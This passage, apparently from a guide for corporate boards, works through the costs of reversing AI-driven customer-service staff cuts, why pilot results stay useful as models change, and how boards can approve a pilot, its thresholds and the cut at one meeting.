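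A plan for reversal should state how long it would take to replace those ten people and what it would cost. Suppose an agent costs $50,000 a year, and finding and training a new one costs $15,000 and takes three months. Contractors could fill in at one and a half times the usual cost. Replacing ten agents would cost $150,000 for hiring and training and $187,500 for contractors. Cutting all 30 posts saves $1.5 million a year, so the company can easily afford to replace ten agents if those cuts prove to be a mistake.

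If the company had dismissed 70 agents and needed 40 of them back, the same calculation would give $1.35 million, and it would have to find 40 people at once. For jobs that depend on tacit knowledge, there may be no realistic plan at any price, in which case the board should demand much stronger evidence before it approves the cut.

### Whether pilots go out of date too quickly

Much of what a pilot teaches doesn't depend on the model, so it stays useful even though AI companies release new models every few months. This answers an objection a board may raise, that the results will be out of date by the time it sees them. In the example, the company now knows how many customers come back, how long the hard chats take and how to tell whether a chat was truly resolved, so it can test a new model much faster, first on a few hundred old chats and then on a small share of live ones.

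Results from failed pilots also go out of date faster than results from successful ones. A newer model can usually do the work an older one could, but it may behave differently in ways that matter to customers. A company should therefore repeat failed tests often and quickly check a working system whenever the vendor changes its model.

### Whether boards that demand proof act too late

If a board meets every three months and a pilot succeeds just after a meeting, management may have to wait until the next one to begin the cuts. In the earlier example, where a successful cut saves $20 million a year, this further delay would cost the company $5 million.

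The board can avoid this by approving the pilot, the thresholds and the cut at the same meeting. Management can then make the cut as soon as the pilot results meet the thresholds. In the meantime, the company can leave some vacancies unfilled.

A board may reasonably approve a cut without a pilot if waiting would cost more than it is worth. It should still ask management to estimate the chance of success and the likely loss, and record why it chose not to wait. The business judgment rule generally protects directors who knowingly take a risk like this, as long as they inform themselves first.
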